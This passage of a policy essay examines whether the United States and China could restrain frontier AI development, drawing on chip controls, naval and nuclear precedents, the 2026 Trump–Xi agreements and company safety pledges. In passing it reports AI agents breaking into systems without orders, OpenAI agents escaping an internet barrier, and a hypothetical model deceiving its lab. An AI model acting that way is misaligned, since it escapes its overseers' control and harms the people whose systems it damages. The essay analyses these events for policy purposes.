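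Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, concluded that America should keep as large a lead as possible. He doesn't believe China wants coexistence. In his view, it would buy advanced American technology only until it could make its own, and then try to dominate the industry. If so, a deal that traded chips for restraint would last only as long as China needed the chips.

Washington has meanwhile been selling its leverage. In August 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia and AMD resume some chip sales to China in return for 15% of the revenue (Bauerle Danzman, *A Strategy of Extraction*, 2026). In December it approved sales of the more powerful H200 chip. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) could find nothing that China had given in return, and noted that Trump had won a trade truce six weeks earlier without offering any chips.

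China then showed limited interest in buying them. In May 2026 Trump said China had not approved purchases of the H200 because "they want to develop their own", according to a commentary from Fudan University. The Carnegie Endowment says China's drive for its own chip industry long predates the American controls, so lifting them would probably not end it. Offering a second-best chip is therefore a weak inducement. China might value the best chips, or the machines for making them, much more highly, but America would find those concessions the hardest to take back.

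Some critics think the controls do harm as well as failing as leverage. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in the Cairo Review, argues that they have blocked an international safety regime, which can't work without China. It also warns that if Beijing thought American companies were close to a decisive advantage using chips made in Taiwan, it might take action against Taiwan that it would not otherwise consider.

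The first claim goes too far. China agreed to government talks on AI while the controls were in force, and its commerce ministry repeated its willingness to talk in the same statement in which it attacked them. But agreeing to talk is much easier than agreeing to stop, and the controls give Chinese officials a good reason to suspect that an American safety proposal is another way of holding them back. The United States introduced its main controls in October 2022 without offering to lift them in return for restraint on AI. Beijing would need evidence that the controls had since become negotiable.

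Waiting could make the controls less useful if the gap between the two countries' models keeps narrowing. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap at two or three months, down from more than a year, though most estimates from 2026 are larger. In December 2026, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* described a choice between bargaining over the controls and enforcing them strictly, and predicted a middle path. That path could be the worst of the three for a deal on restraint, because China would resent the controls without being much constrained by them.

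Friedman suggests easing controls conditionally, as part of a gradual agreement with limited inspections and concessions that either side can reverse. Chip sales are hard to reverse. Renting China computing time in data centres outside its territory would be easier to stop, and would let inspectors see some of what Chinese companies did with it. But China would then depend on a service that America could switch off, so it would probably want a concession that was harder to withdraw.

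### The Washington Naval Treaty

The best-known test of an unequal limit is the treaty that the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed in Washington in February 1922. It allowed the American and British navies 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers each, and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. Japan had asked for 70% of the American total and got 60%.

The difference mattered because Japanese planners believed an attacking fleet had to be 50% larger than the defending one. At 70%, the American fleet would have been 43% larger than Japan's, and at 60% it was 67% larger. An unequal AI limit could cause the same trouble if either side thought a certain margin would be decisive.

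Japan accepted for roughly the reasons Goldstein and Salib's approach requires. Its navy minister, Kato Tomosaburo, judged that Japan could not win a building race against a much richer country, so a treaty that restrained America was better than none. The United States offered to scrap more ships than it asked either Britain or Japan to scrap, and promised not to build new fortifications in Guam or the Philippines. That left Japan fairly secure in its own waters despite its smaller fleet. American codebreakers had also read Tokyo's telegrams and knew it would settle for 60%.

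The limits lasted almost 15 years, longer than Plan A's slowdown. They also pushed the competition into cruisers, which the treaty did not limit in number, until a second treaty in 1930 covered those too. Japan's prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, forced that treaty past the country's naval leaders. A nationalist shot him the same year, and he later died of his wounds. In 1934 Japan demanded a common upper limit for all the main navies. When Britain and America refused, it gave notice, and the limits expired at the end of 1936.

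A follower can accept second place for a time if it expects to do worse without a deal and gets something valuable in return. Japan's withdrawal supports Goldstein and Salib's claim that a follower won't accept second place permanently. A treaty could address this by scheduling the follower's rise to parity, for example by raising China's limit each year until it equalled America's. China would then forfeit the remaining increases if it left early. But America would have more reason to leave as parity approached, so the schedule would only shift the incentive to withdraw from China to America.

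An unequal ceiling may also be harder to accept for AI than for navies. A fleet three-fifths the size of America's could protect Japan because the Pacific is wide and the United States also had to guard the Atlantic. Distance does not protect a country from a more capable AI system, which can attack computers anywhere. China would need another form of security in exchange. Plan A, for example, proposes giving it the power to disable American data centres.

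Japan's later history is a warning about throttling. In the summer of 1941 the United States cut off Japan's oil to halt its expansion in Asia. Japan had reserves for perhaps two years, and its leaders decided to go to war while they still had fuel. The danger is smaller with China, which can make some of its own chips and is not fighting a war that depends on them. But a threat to throttle is safest when the country under pressure can see an acceptable deal and still has time to take it.

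## Can restraint hold without a treaty?

The naval powers bargained for three months in Washington before they agreed on a 5:5:3 ratio for capital ships. The United States and China haven't started a comparable negotiation over AI, and they may not need one if tacit restraint works. Neither government would then have to ratify anything, and each could tell its public that it had conceded nothing.

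### Limits that nobody negotiates

Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) explains how rivals can settle on a limit without discussing it. Schelling asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if the two had made no plans and couldn't communicate. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and almost all chose noon. Noon is a better choice than 11:40 only because each person expects the other to think of it.

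Enemies can find limits in the same way. Both sides in Europe had poison gas in the Second World War, and neither used it on the battlefield. Schelling pointed out that "no gas" is a rule everyone understands. "Some gas" would have raised questions of how much, where and against whom, and enemies can't settle those just by watching each other.

A tacit limit should be simple enough for both sides to describe it the same way, and each must be able to see whether the other is keeping it. It also needs to be hard to change gradually. Suppose two countries informally limit the size of training runs, but each tolerates a run 10% larger than the largest it has already accepted. If the largest run grows by that much every three months, the limit more than doubles in two years without either country clearly breaking it.

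### Three nuclear cases

In March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a series of nuclear tests, announced that it would stop testing if others did. The United States and Britain kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed that September. President Eisenhower had meanwhile offered to suspend American tests for a year from 31 October, when talks on a test ban were to open in Geneva. The Soviet Union tested twice more in the first days of November. Eisenhower said this released America from its promise, but he kept it, and none of the three countries openly tested a nuclear weapon for almost three years.

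The line against nuclear testing was close to ideal by Schelling's standards, since a bomb either explodes or doesn't, and other countries can detect a large explosion from far away. But the line was less clear for very small releases of nuclear energy. American scientists secretly carried out about 35 experiments at Los Alamos that each released less nuclear energy than a pound of high explosive, and their government chose not to count them as tests.

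The more serious weakness was that neither side could see the other preparing to test. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower said the United States was free to resume testing, though he promised to give notice first. The Soviet Union announced on 30 August 1961 that it would resume, and did so two days later. It exploded more than 50 devices in about ten weeks, including the largest ever tested, and the series must have taken months to prepare. The United States resumed underground tests within about two weeks but wasn't ready to test in the atmosphere until the following April. In March 1962 President Kennedy said his country had learned never again to offer "an uninspected moratorium".

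The second case concerned the material for bombs. On 20 April 1964, after exchanging private letters, President Johnson and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev announced parallel cuts. Counting earlier reductions, America would make 20% less plutonium and 40% less enriched uranium. Khrushchev promised to stop building two large plutonium reactors and to reduce the enrichment of uranium for weapons "substantially" over several years. No inspectors checked either promise. America stopped making highly enriched uranium for weapons that year, but the Soviet Union continued until the late 1980s. It is hard to say whether the Soviet Union broke its promise on uranium, because "substantially" has no definite meaning and nobody had agreed on a starting figure.

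The third case went much further. On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that America would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range land-based missiles, and take tactical nuclear weapons off its surface ships and attack submarines. Mikhail Gorbachev replied eight days later with a similar list, much as in Osgood's scheme of matched steps. The two countries withdrew thousands of warheads in a fraction of the time a treaty would have taken. These promises were clearer than those of 1964 because most covered a whole category of weapon. But they too lacked inspections, and since 2004 American officials have said they doubt Russia eliminated all the ground-forces warheads it had promised to destroy.

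In 1964 and 1991 the leaders were largely giving up things they no longer wanted. In 1964 America had more bomb material than it needed. In 1991 Bush had little use for nuclear artillery and was afraid of losing track of Soviet warheads as the country fell apart. Only the test moratorium required both sides to give up something they still valued, and only the moratorium collapsed. Frontier AI is much more like nuclear testing in 1958 than nuclear artillery in 1991. A country could also fully observe an AI moratorium while storing up progress for when it ended.

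### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments' first official talks on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024, produced no joint statement. Their clearest agreement came that November in Lima, where Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included this affirmation in their accounts of the meeting. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022, and six months before the Lima meeting an American official had publicly invited China and Russia to match it.

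When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the two countries agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Former American officials told Chow that such talks would show Washington more of China's advances and weaknesses, which is useful even if neither side makes a concession. Chinese state media said Washington wanted the talks because it feared that Beijing was gaining an advantage (Asia Times, 2026).

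Hopes for something more ambitious rose briefly before Xi's visit to Washington in September. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a paper from a left-leaning think tank, proposed five results:

- an "AI red phone" for urgent safety problems
- a definition of the security threats that would justify pacing
- a regular working group on pacing
- a joint declaration in favour of publishing research on alignment and control
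- a statement by both presidents about the risk of losing control of AI

The proposed definition took up an idea from a post by China's state broadcaster, which had asked for a distinction between genuine security threats and "merely technological competition". But on 8 September Treasury Secretary Bessent said of a pause, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." A Chinese official could say the same about the Americans, and tacit restraint can't begin while both sides reason this way.

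The September meeting produced the red phone, as a channel for AI incidents, and a general dialogue about AI's risks and benefits. It did not produce the definition, the declaration on research or a commitment to discuss pacing. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. The analysts it cites saw no major breakthrough but thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

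The channel still has no public definition of an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough to justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reported that before the summit the Americans had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. Those alerts would cover a rogue AI attacking a power grid, but they might not cover a laboratory's discovery that its new model had been deceiving it, which the other country would have good reason to want to know about.

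Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither side has explained how this will work.

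These agreements cover how armed forces use AI and how the two governments communicate about it. None of them slows AI development, and each country can still train whatever it likes. *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026) reports that both presidents had rebuffed the American companies' calls to slow down. Bessent said the Shenzhen understanding had "nothing to do with competition", and his government had tightened China's access to advanced chips three days before the meeting. Sarah Kreps, quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), thinks both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but find it very difficult to take aggressive action together because both also value AI as a means of competing.

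### Two versions of the same understanding

Without a signed text, the public record of an understanding consists of what each side says about it. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two governments' September announcements together. The sentences on AI are almost identical apart from the name of the technology, but the accounts of Shenzhen differ much more.

| Subject | American wording | Chinese wording |
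|---|---|---|
| The September dialogue | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" |
| The new channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Human control, after Shenzhen | No "major military operation" without a human involved | AI "always remains under human control" |
| Global governance | Dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" | The UN is the "main channel" |

The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese text, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), doesn't use the phrase. If the two presidents ever promised to keep super intelligence under control, it wouldn't be clear whether they meant all AI.

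The difference over Shenzhen is more important. In China's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks and for human control, but the account doesn't mention military decisions. Xi had used almost the same words about control in September, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), so his November remark may repeat a standard phrase rather than report a new commitment. China may well accept Bessent's version, but that version would be easier to rely on if Beijing had published it too.

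Bessent's version is also loose. He first spoke of humans taking part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then only of "major" operations. An officer who spends one minute approving a computer's list of 100 targets has taken part in the decision. The Lima sentence covers much less but is much clearer, because a decision to use a nuclear weapon is hard to confuse with any other. "Human control" is similarly unclear in China, where experts define losing control of AI in many different ways, as the Center for American Progress notes.

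The two governments disagree about whether their dialogue should lead to wider rules. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected any move towards global governance. Asked whether talks between the two countries were enough, China's foreign ministry said it favoured the UN as the main channel but was also willing to keep talking to Washington (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)). The disagreement needn't prevent tacit restraint between the two, which involves no global institution, but it would matter if they later needed other countries to hold back as well.

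### Which AI limits are clear enough?

The next table applies Schelling's tests to some possible limits.

| Limit | Is there a natural line? | Could the rival see a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| No AI in the decision to use nuclear weapons | Yes | Hardly |
| No construction of large data centres | Mostly, though "large" needs a number | Yes, by satellite |
| No training run above a set amount of compute | No | Not from outside |
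| No release of models better than today's best | Roughly | Yes, but not if a company uses a model only internally |
| No automated AI research | No | No |
| No superintelligence | In principle | Perhaps only after someone has built it |

The limits that supporters of restraint care about most would be hard to maintain without a treaty. Automated AI research has no natural boundary and takes place inside companies, where outsiders can't easily observe it. A compute limit has similar problems. Round numbers can attract agreement, but European law uses 10²⁵ FLOP as a threshold for extra duties, while an American executive order of 2023, since revoked, used a figure ten times higher, 10²⁶. Nobody can tell from outside a data centre how large a training run is, or whether it is a training run at all.

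The nuclear rule passes the first test and fails the second. It may hold anyway, because neither president is likely to want a machine to start a nuclear war, whatever the other does. This also makes it weak evidence that the two countries could hold back from something they do want.

A halt to building large data centres looks like the best candidate. Satellites can detect construction sites, and a ban on building any is a much clearer rule than an agreement to build fewer. Construction also takes months, so a country that resumed would give its rival more warning than the Soviet Union gave when it resumed nuclear testing in 1961. Davidson's proposal and Gan's model give further reasons to restrict hardware first. However, companies could put newer chips into existing buildings, and researchers would keep improving algorithms. A construction halt would also stop an investment boom that both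 governments want. It is possible in principle, but neither government has shown any sign of trying it.

When restraint is hard to see, governments can explain it. In 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models temporarily and got OpenAI to limit the release of another. China could see these interventions, but the US framework for reviewing new models is secret, so China can't tell what rule the Americans are following or how to match it. Helen Toner of Georgetown University, quoted by the Center for American Progress, thinks that honestly showing what Americans are observing and doing about it would be "a huge way to influence China". Publishing the framework would be an easy way to start.

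### Restraint through fear of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, argue that the two countries will hold back without trust, inspections or even a shared belief that AI is dangerous. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

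Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that neither the United States nor China should expect a bid for dominance through superintelligence to succeed, because each can already sabotage the other's. If the United States made an all-out attempt to build superintelligence, China would have reason to stop it. China would be at America's mercy if the attempt succeeded, and would share in the disaster if the United States lost control of the system. In their view, China could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil training runs, then attack power supplies, and as a last resort bomb data centres, which are large, fixed and hard to defend. The United States could do the same to China. To make this situation more stable, Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to spell out how they would escalate, build data centres away from cities and let rivals see more of what they are doing.

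Most other forms of restraint fail when a government thinks the danger of losing control of AI is a hoax, but this theory covers that case. Reassurance wouldn't stop such a government from racing, but the prospect of losing its data centres might.

The difficulty is knowing when to attack. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold questions whether states could reliably detect that a rival was close to superintelligence. Nuclear deterrence only requires a state to respond to an attack, which is unmistakable. Under MAIM, a government has to strike a project that hasn't yet harmed anyone, based on a forecast. If its threshold is too high, it may act too late, and if it's too low, it will attack ordinary commercial research. This is Schelling's problem in a more dangerous form, because a misunderstanding about the line could now start a war.

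Sabotage also may not delay a country for long. If the target could replace its chips and rebuild in about four months, the fastest that a frontier data centre has been built so far, the attacker would have to destroy its capacity about 30 times to hold it back for ten years. Each attack would also encourage the target to hide its next project or spread it over more sites.

A threat that would achieve so little at such a risk is hard to believe. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND criticised MAIM in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), partly because preventive attacks could escalate. History gives some support to this doubt. In 1963 and 1964 American officials seriously considered a preventive attack on China's nuclear weapons programme, and sounded out the Soviet Union about acting together. They decided against it, even though China, unlike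 today, couldn't have retaliated with nuclear weapons. China tested its first bomb in October 1964. Israel and the United States have bombed nuclear sites in Iraq, Syria and Iran, but none of those countries had a nuclear weapon.

Threats of covert cyberattacks are more credible than threats of missile strikes, and such attacks might be enough to make a crash programme slower and less reliable. But fear of them would deter only an obvious bid for dominance. It would give companies no reason to slow the steady commercial progress that could also lead to dominance. In Root's RAND model, mutual sabotage reduces growth in both countries.

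The break-ins by American AI agents in summer 2026 point to another risk. If such an agent damaged a Chinese laboratory without anyone ordering it to, Beijing might mistake the damage for American sabotage and respond in kind. Preventing that mistake is probably the best use for the new incident channel. Bessent said in November that the wider dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times.

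A channel can help with mistakes of this kind, but MAIM would also require each government to tell the other which projects it would attack, and to show the other enough to confirm that it had no such project itself. To do that reliably, they would have to negotiate definitions and some form of inspection, which are the hardest parts of a treaty.

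## Can governments and companies keep a promise to hold back?

Even if the American president and Xi Jinping in good faith signed a treaty to give up specific AI projects, each would have reason to doubt that the other could keep it. The political scientist Robert Putnam used the term "involuntary defection" for cases in which people at home won't let leaders keep a promise they made sincerely.

### Bargaining abroad and at home

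In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), Putnam described international negotiation as a two-level game. Leaders bargain with each other while each also bargains with the people at home who must approve the deal or carry it out. He used the term "win-set" for the range of agreements those people would accept. A deal is possible only if the two countries' win-sets overlap.

Suppose the United States and China are negotiating an equal cut in research on AI capabilities. Xi will accept any cut of at least 30%, because a smaller one wouldn't be worth letting in foreign inspectors. The result depends on who has to approve the deal in Washington.

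| Who must approve in the United States | Largest cut they would accept | Cuts both countries could approve |
|---|---|---|
| The president alone | 60% | 30% to 60% |
| The president and a majority of Congress | 40% | 30% to 40% |
| The president and two-thirds of the Senate | 20% | None |

It can help a negotiator if the Senate would ratify only a fairly narrow range of deals, because the negotiator can truthfully say that it would reject further concessions. In this case, the range is so narrow that no treaty is possible. The president could still agree to a 50% cut without asking Congress, but Beijing would know that most of Congress opposed it and that the next president could cancel it.

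### What binds the next president?

Under the US Constitution, a treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 of the 100 can always block one. In December 2010 the Senate approved New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, by 71 votes to 26, six more than it needed. To help win support, President Barack Obama had promised about $85 billion over ten years for the nuclear weapons complex. Winning the last few votes for an AI treaty could take even larger concessions, because the treaty would restrict a large and fast-growing industry.

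Obama didn't submit the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as a treaty. During the talks, 47 Republican senators wrote to Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke such an agreement "with the stroke of a pen". Donald Trump withdrew in May 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the nuclear limits. About a year later, Iran began to exceed them.

A Senate vote might not have saved the deal. The Senate approved the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences by 88 votes to 2, and President George W. Bush withdrew from it 30 years later without asking the Senate again. Trump left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in the same way. Ratification makes a treaty much harder to join but only slightly harder to leave. It may help mainly because a deal that can win 67 votes has enough support in both parties that the next president is less likely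 to want to leave.

New START outlasted several changes of president and was in force for 15 years, longer than the slowdown in Plan A, although Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty allowed only one extension, which the two countries had already used. In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to keep to its main limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but his government didn't formally accept before the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. An AI agreement with a fixed end date would also need renewing to continue, possibly when the two governments were barely speaking.

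A promise can also weaken while the same president is in office. In May 2026 Trump said that he and Xi had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails" on AI. *President Trump's AI Leadership is winning support* (Salvador, 2026), a commentary for the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, praised the talks and raised the prospect of a Nobel Peace Prize. By October Trump was rejecting calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), barely a week after the two governments had agreed on a channel for AI incidents. Chinese officials could reasonably wonder which position would last.

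### Money and public opinion in the United States

AI companies and their investors have a lot to lose from restraint and can spend heavily to prevent it. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict AI rules, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side, so the industry isn't united. But a treaty would need the support of 67 senators, so its opponents would have to win over only 34.

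Many voters' savings also depend on AI. Axios reported in July that roughly 40% of the stock market was tied to expectations about AI. If a slowdown cut the value of those shares by a quarter, the whole market would fall by about 10%, even if no other share lost value. A president would have to explain that loss to voters before anyone could tell whether the slowdown had prevented a disaster.

Opinion polls are much more favourable to restraint, though the answers depend on the question.

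- Roussel and colleagues report that about 60% of Americans supported the 2023 call for a six-month pause. When the research group Rethink Priorities asked about a pause in its own words that year, 51% were in favour and 25% against.
- The 64% who opposed building superintelligence for now were answering a question about waiting until it was safe and controllable. Few people will say they want an unsafe product, so this tells a politician little about what voters would give up.
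- Gallup asked a harder question in 2025. Given a choice, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, ran the poll behind the 64% figure, and two of Roussel's co-authors work there. Gallup has no such stake, and its result is the most useful of the three because its question included a drawback. However, Gallup didn't ask whether people would accept Chinese inspectors in American data centres. Senators also risk little by ignoring a majority whose votes don't depend on the issue.

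Some of the pressure for restraint comes from Trump's own side. *Tech insiders are building bunkers*, an opinion article in the conservative Washington Examiner, urged him to use Xi's September visit to secure "a strong international agreement" and end a reckless competition. Conservative support matters more than its size suggests, because a treaty could hardly get 67 votes in the Senate without Republicans. A Republican president might also find it easier than a Democrat to present a deal with China as tough bargaining.

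### What could undo a Chinese promise?

Xi doesn't have to win over an opposition party, so his win-set, the range of agreements he could get approved at home, may be larger than an American president's. But he still depends on others to carry out what he signs. Local governments in China have subsidised AI companies and built data centres to bring in growth, and their officials would have reason to protect those investments from an order to slow down.

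Something similar happened with CFC-11, a gas that destroys the ozone layer. Countries had agreed to stop producing it by 2010, but in 2018 scientists reported that emissions had been rising for several years. They later traced much of the increase to the eastern Chinese provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Beijing cracked down, and emissions soon fell. The central government had probably not planned this breach, and it acted once foreigners could prove what was happening. But the proof came from instruments that measure gases in the air, and no such instrument can detect a secret training run.

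Companies are probably a smaller obstacle to keeping such a promise in China than in the United States. In November 2020 Chinese regulators halted the initial public offering of Ant Group, a financial company, two days before it was due to take place. It would have been the largest in history. A government that can do this can also order a company to stop training a model if it wants to.

The armed forces are harder to judge. In January 2011 the Chinese military flew a new stealth fighter while the US defence secretary, Robert Gates, was visiting Beijing. Gates came away thinking that President Hu Jintao hadn't known about it beforehand. Xi has since tightened his control over the military, so a general is less likely to surprise him. A foreign government would still have to worry that Xi himself had approved a military project outside the agreement, and a civilian regulator would have no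 power to stop it.

No independent court, legislature or newspaper could hold Xi to a promise he wanted to break. China abolished its presidential term limits in 2018, which makes a sudden change of leader less likely but leaves the promise dependent on one man. If he died or changed his mind, nobody outside the leadership would know what came next.

These doubts add up over a long agreement. Suppose a ten-year deal begins in 2029. New American presidential terms will start in 2033 and 2037, and the Chinese Communist Party should hold congresses, where it chooses its leaders, in 2032 and 2037. If each American term has a 25% chance of ending the deal and each congress a 10% chance, the deal has only a 46% chance of surviving all four, even if the leaders who signed it were sincere. It might be worth signing anyway, because each side could resume development if the other left, but neither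 should give up anything that it would need ten years to recover.

### Investors, contracts and competition law

Whether a company can keep a promise to hold back depends partly on its investors. In its draft share prospectus, Anthropic laid out a path to a value above $2 trillion and warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Sam Altman said that OpenAI would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". Meanwhile, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, who will also expect a return.

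Anthropic has some protection from its shareholders because a trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, can elect most of its board. But the trust can't cancel the company's bills. In a securities filing of 2 November, reported by Fortune, Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That equals 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate of $17 billion a quarter. But revenue had grown by 47% in three months, and after four more quarters of such growth, the commitments would equal less than three years of revenue. So Anthropic can probably afford its contracts if it keeps growing quickly, but would be in serious trouble if it stopped growing.

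This is a strong reason to doubt that Anthropic would accept a long halt in building data centres. It is a weaker objection to a cap on research compute, because the company could use the chips it has paid for to serve customers. Its revenue would then depend on whether rivals also held back, since customers can quickly move to a better model.

The companies could agree to slow down together, but that might be illegal. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the main American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment, and they settled the case by promising not to conspire in this way. A judge could see an agreement to delay better AI models in much the same way.

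A safety motive may not protect AI companies from antitrust law if they agree to slow down together. In the 1970s an engineers' society banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this argument and said that anyone who thought competition was unsafe should take the matter to Congress. AI companies can legally campaign together for a law that slows all of them, and each can slow down on its own. The legal risk of agreeing among themselves is the difficulty behind Amodei's request for government support. A government that wants companies to "self-police" could at least tell them which agreements it won't prosecute.

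### Promises that depend on what rivals do

Companies have written the possibility of a race into their own safety policies. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework says that OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires for dangerous models if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

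Anthropic's policy once had a similar exception. Under the February 2026 version, which dropped the broader promise mentioned earlier, Anthropic would delay a highly dangerous model if it had a significant lead, but not necessarily if competitors were close behind. The leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the condition of a significant lead might never be met.

There is a reasonable case for such exceptions. If a reckless company has released a dangerous model, a careful one may reduce the danger very little by holding back alone. A promise with a stated exception is also more believable than an absolute one that everyone expects the company to abandon. OpenAI's clause has a better default than Amodei's pledge to pause if China does, because OpenAI keeps its safeguards until another developer releases a dangerous model.

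This exception means that one company weakening its safeguards can free all the others to do the same. Suppose company A weakens its safeguards, B decides that this justifies slightly weakening its own, and C then cites both to weaken its own too. B and C have kept their promises, but the industry is now less safe. Each company also judges for itself whether the exception applies, when it would profit from deciding that it does. An outside body could make that judgment instead, which would make the exception harder to abuse.

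### What the White House Accord requires

On 29 September 2026, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general, which an executive order made official the same day, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of checks that companies developing frontier models should have:

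1. internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment, and keep it from hacking other systems
2. an internal team that tests whether those controls work
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

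The Accord creates no new legal obligations. Trump called it "morally binding", but it states no consequences for a company that ignores it, according to *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (The News International, 2026). The companies had already adopted several of the practices in the Accord (Deutscher, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, 2026). Some of those practices had failed that summer, when OpenAI's agents got past a barrier meant to keep them off the internet.

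The vaguest part of the Accord is the outside audit. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the Accord doesn't say who is qualified to do the audit or what makes an auditor independent. A company could hire the firm that helped design its controls, or limit the audit to the parts it expected to pass. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and might gain business from stricter standards, but the Accord does leave these questions open. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, also complains that companies remain free to decide the scope and scale of their own oversight.

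A more basic limitation for mutual restraint is that none of the four layers slows AI development. A company could satisfy all of them and still train its next model as fast as it liked. No Chinese company signed, and the Accord contains no limit for Beijing to match. It could still be a foundation for restraint, because a later limit on the pace of development will be easier to check if outside evaluators are already working inside the American companies. Basu reports that Amodei told reporters the Accord was only "a start", whereas David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility.

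### What would make a promise credible?

A law is harder to abandon than a commitment made by the president alone, because Congress has to vote to repeal it. If Congress limited automated AI research by statute, a president who left an agreement with China wouldn't automatically free American companies from the limit, though officials might not enforce it. The statute could also say what evidence of Chinese cheating would suspend the limit, so Beijing would know in advance what would end American restraint. In his November essay, Amodei proposes writing risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators into law, along with the speed limits described earlier.

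To hold companies to their promises, penalties would have to be large enough to matter to them. A 2025 California law requires big AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, which turns a voluntary policy into a legal duty. But the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and Anthropic earned that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter. A company can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change.

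Outside evaluators make a promise more credible if they can report unfavorable findings without the company's permission. Desai wants them to disclose commercial ties, explain their methods and submit to independent review. It would also help if companies paid into a common fund and a public body chose the evaluators, so that evaluators didn't have to worry about losing contracts for being strict.

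Sacrifices are another way to persuade a doubtful rival, but their timing matters. In 1997 the political scientist James Fearon distinguished between sinking costs and tying hands. A promiser sinks costs by making a sacrifice that it bears whatever happens later. Anthropic's training delay, for example, is evidence that the company is willing to give something up now. But the delay gives the company no reason to hold back next year, because breaking a later promise wouldn't increase the loss from the delay. A promiser ties its hands by arranging to lose something only if it breaks the promise.

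A company could commit itself to holding back by selling most of its compute under multi-year contracts with heavy penalties for taking it back. Long contracts now push Anthropic to keep growing, but these would make returning to the race expensive. Plan A applies the same idea to governments by putting each country's new data centres within the other's reach.

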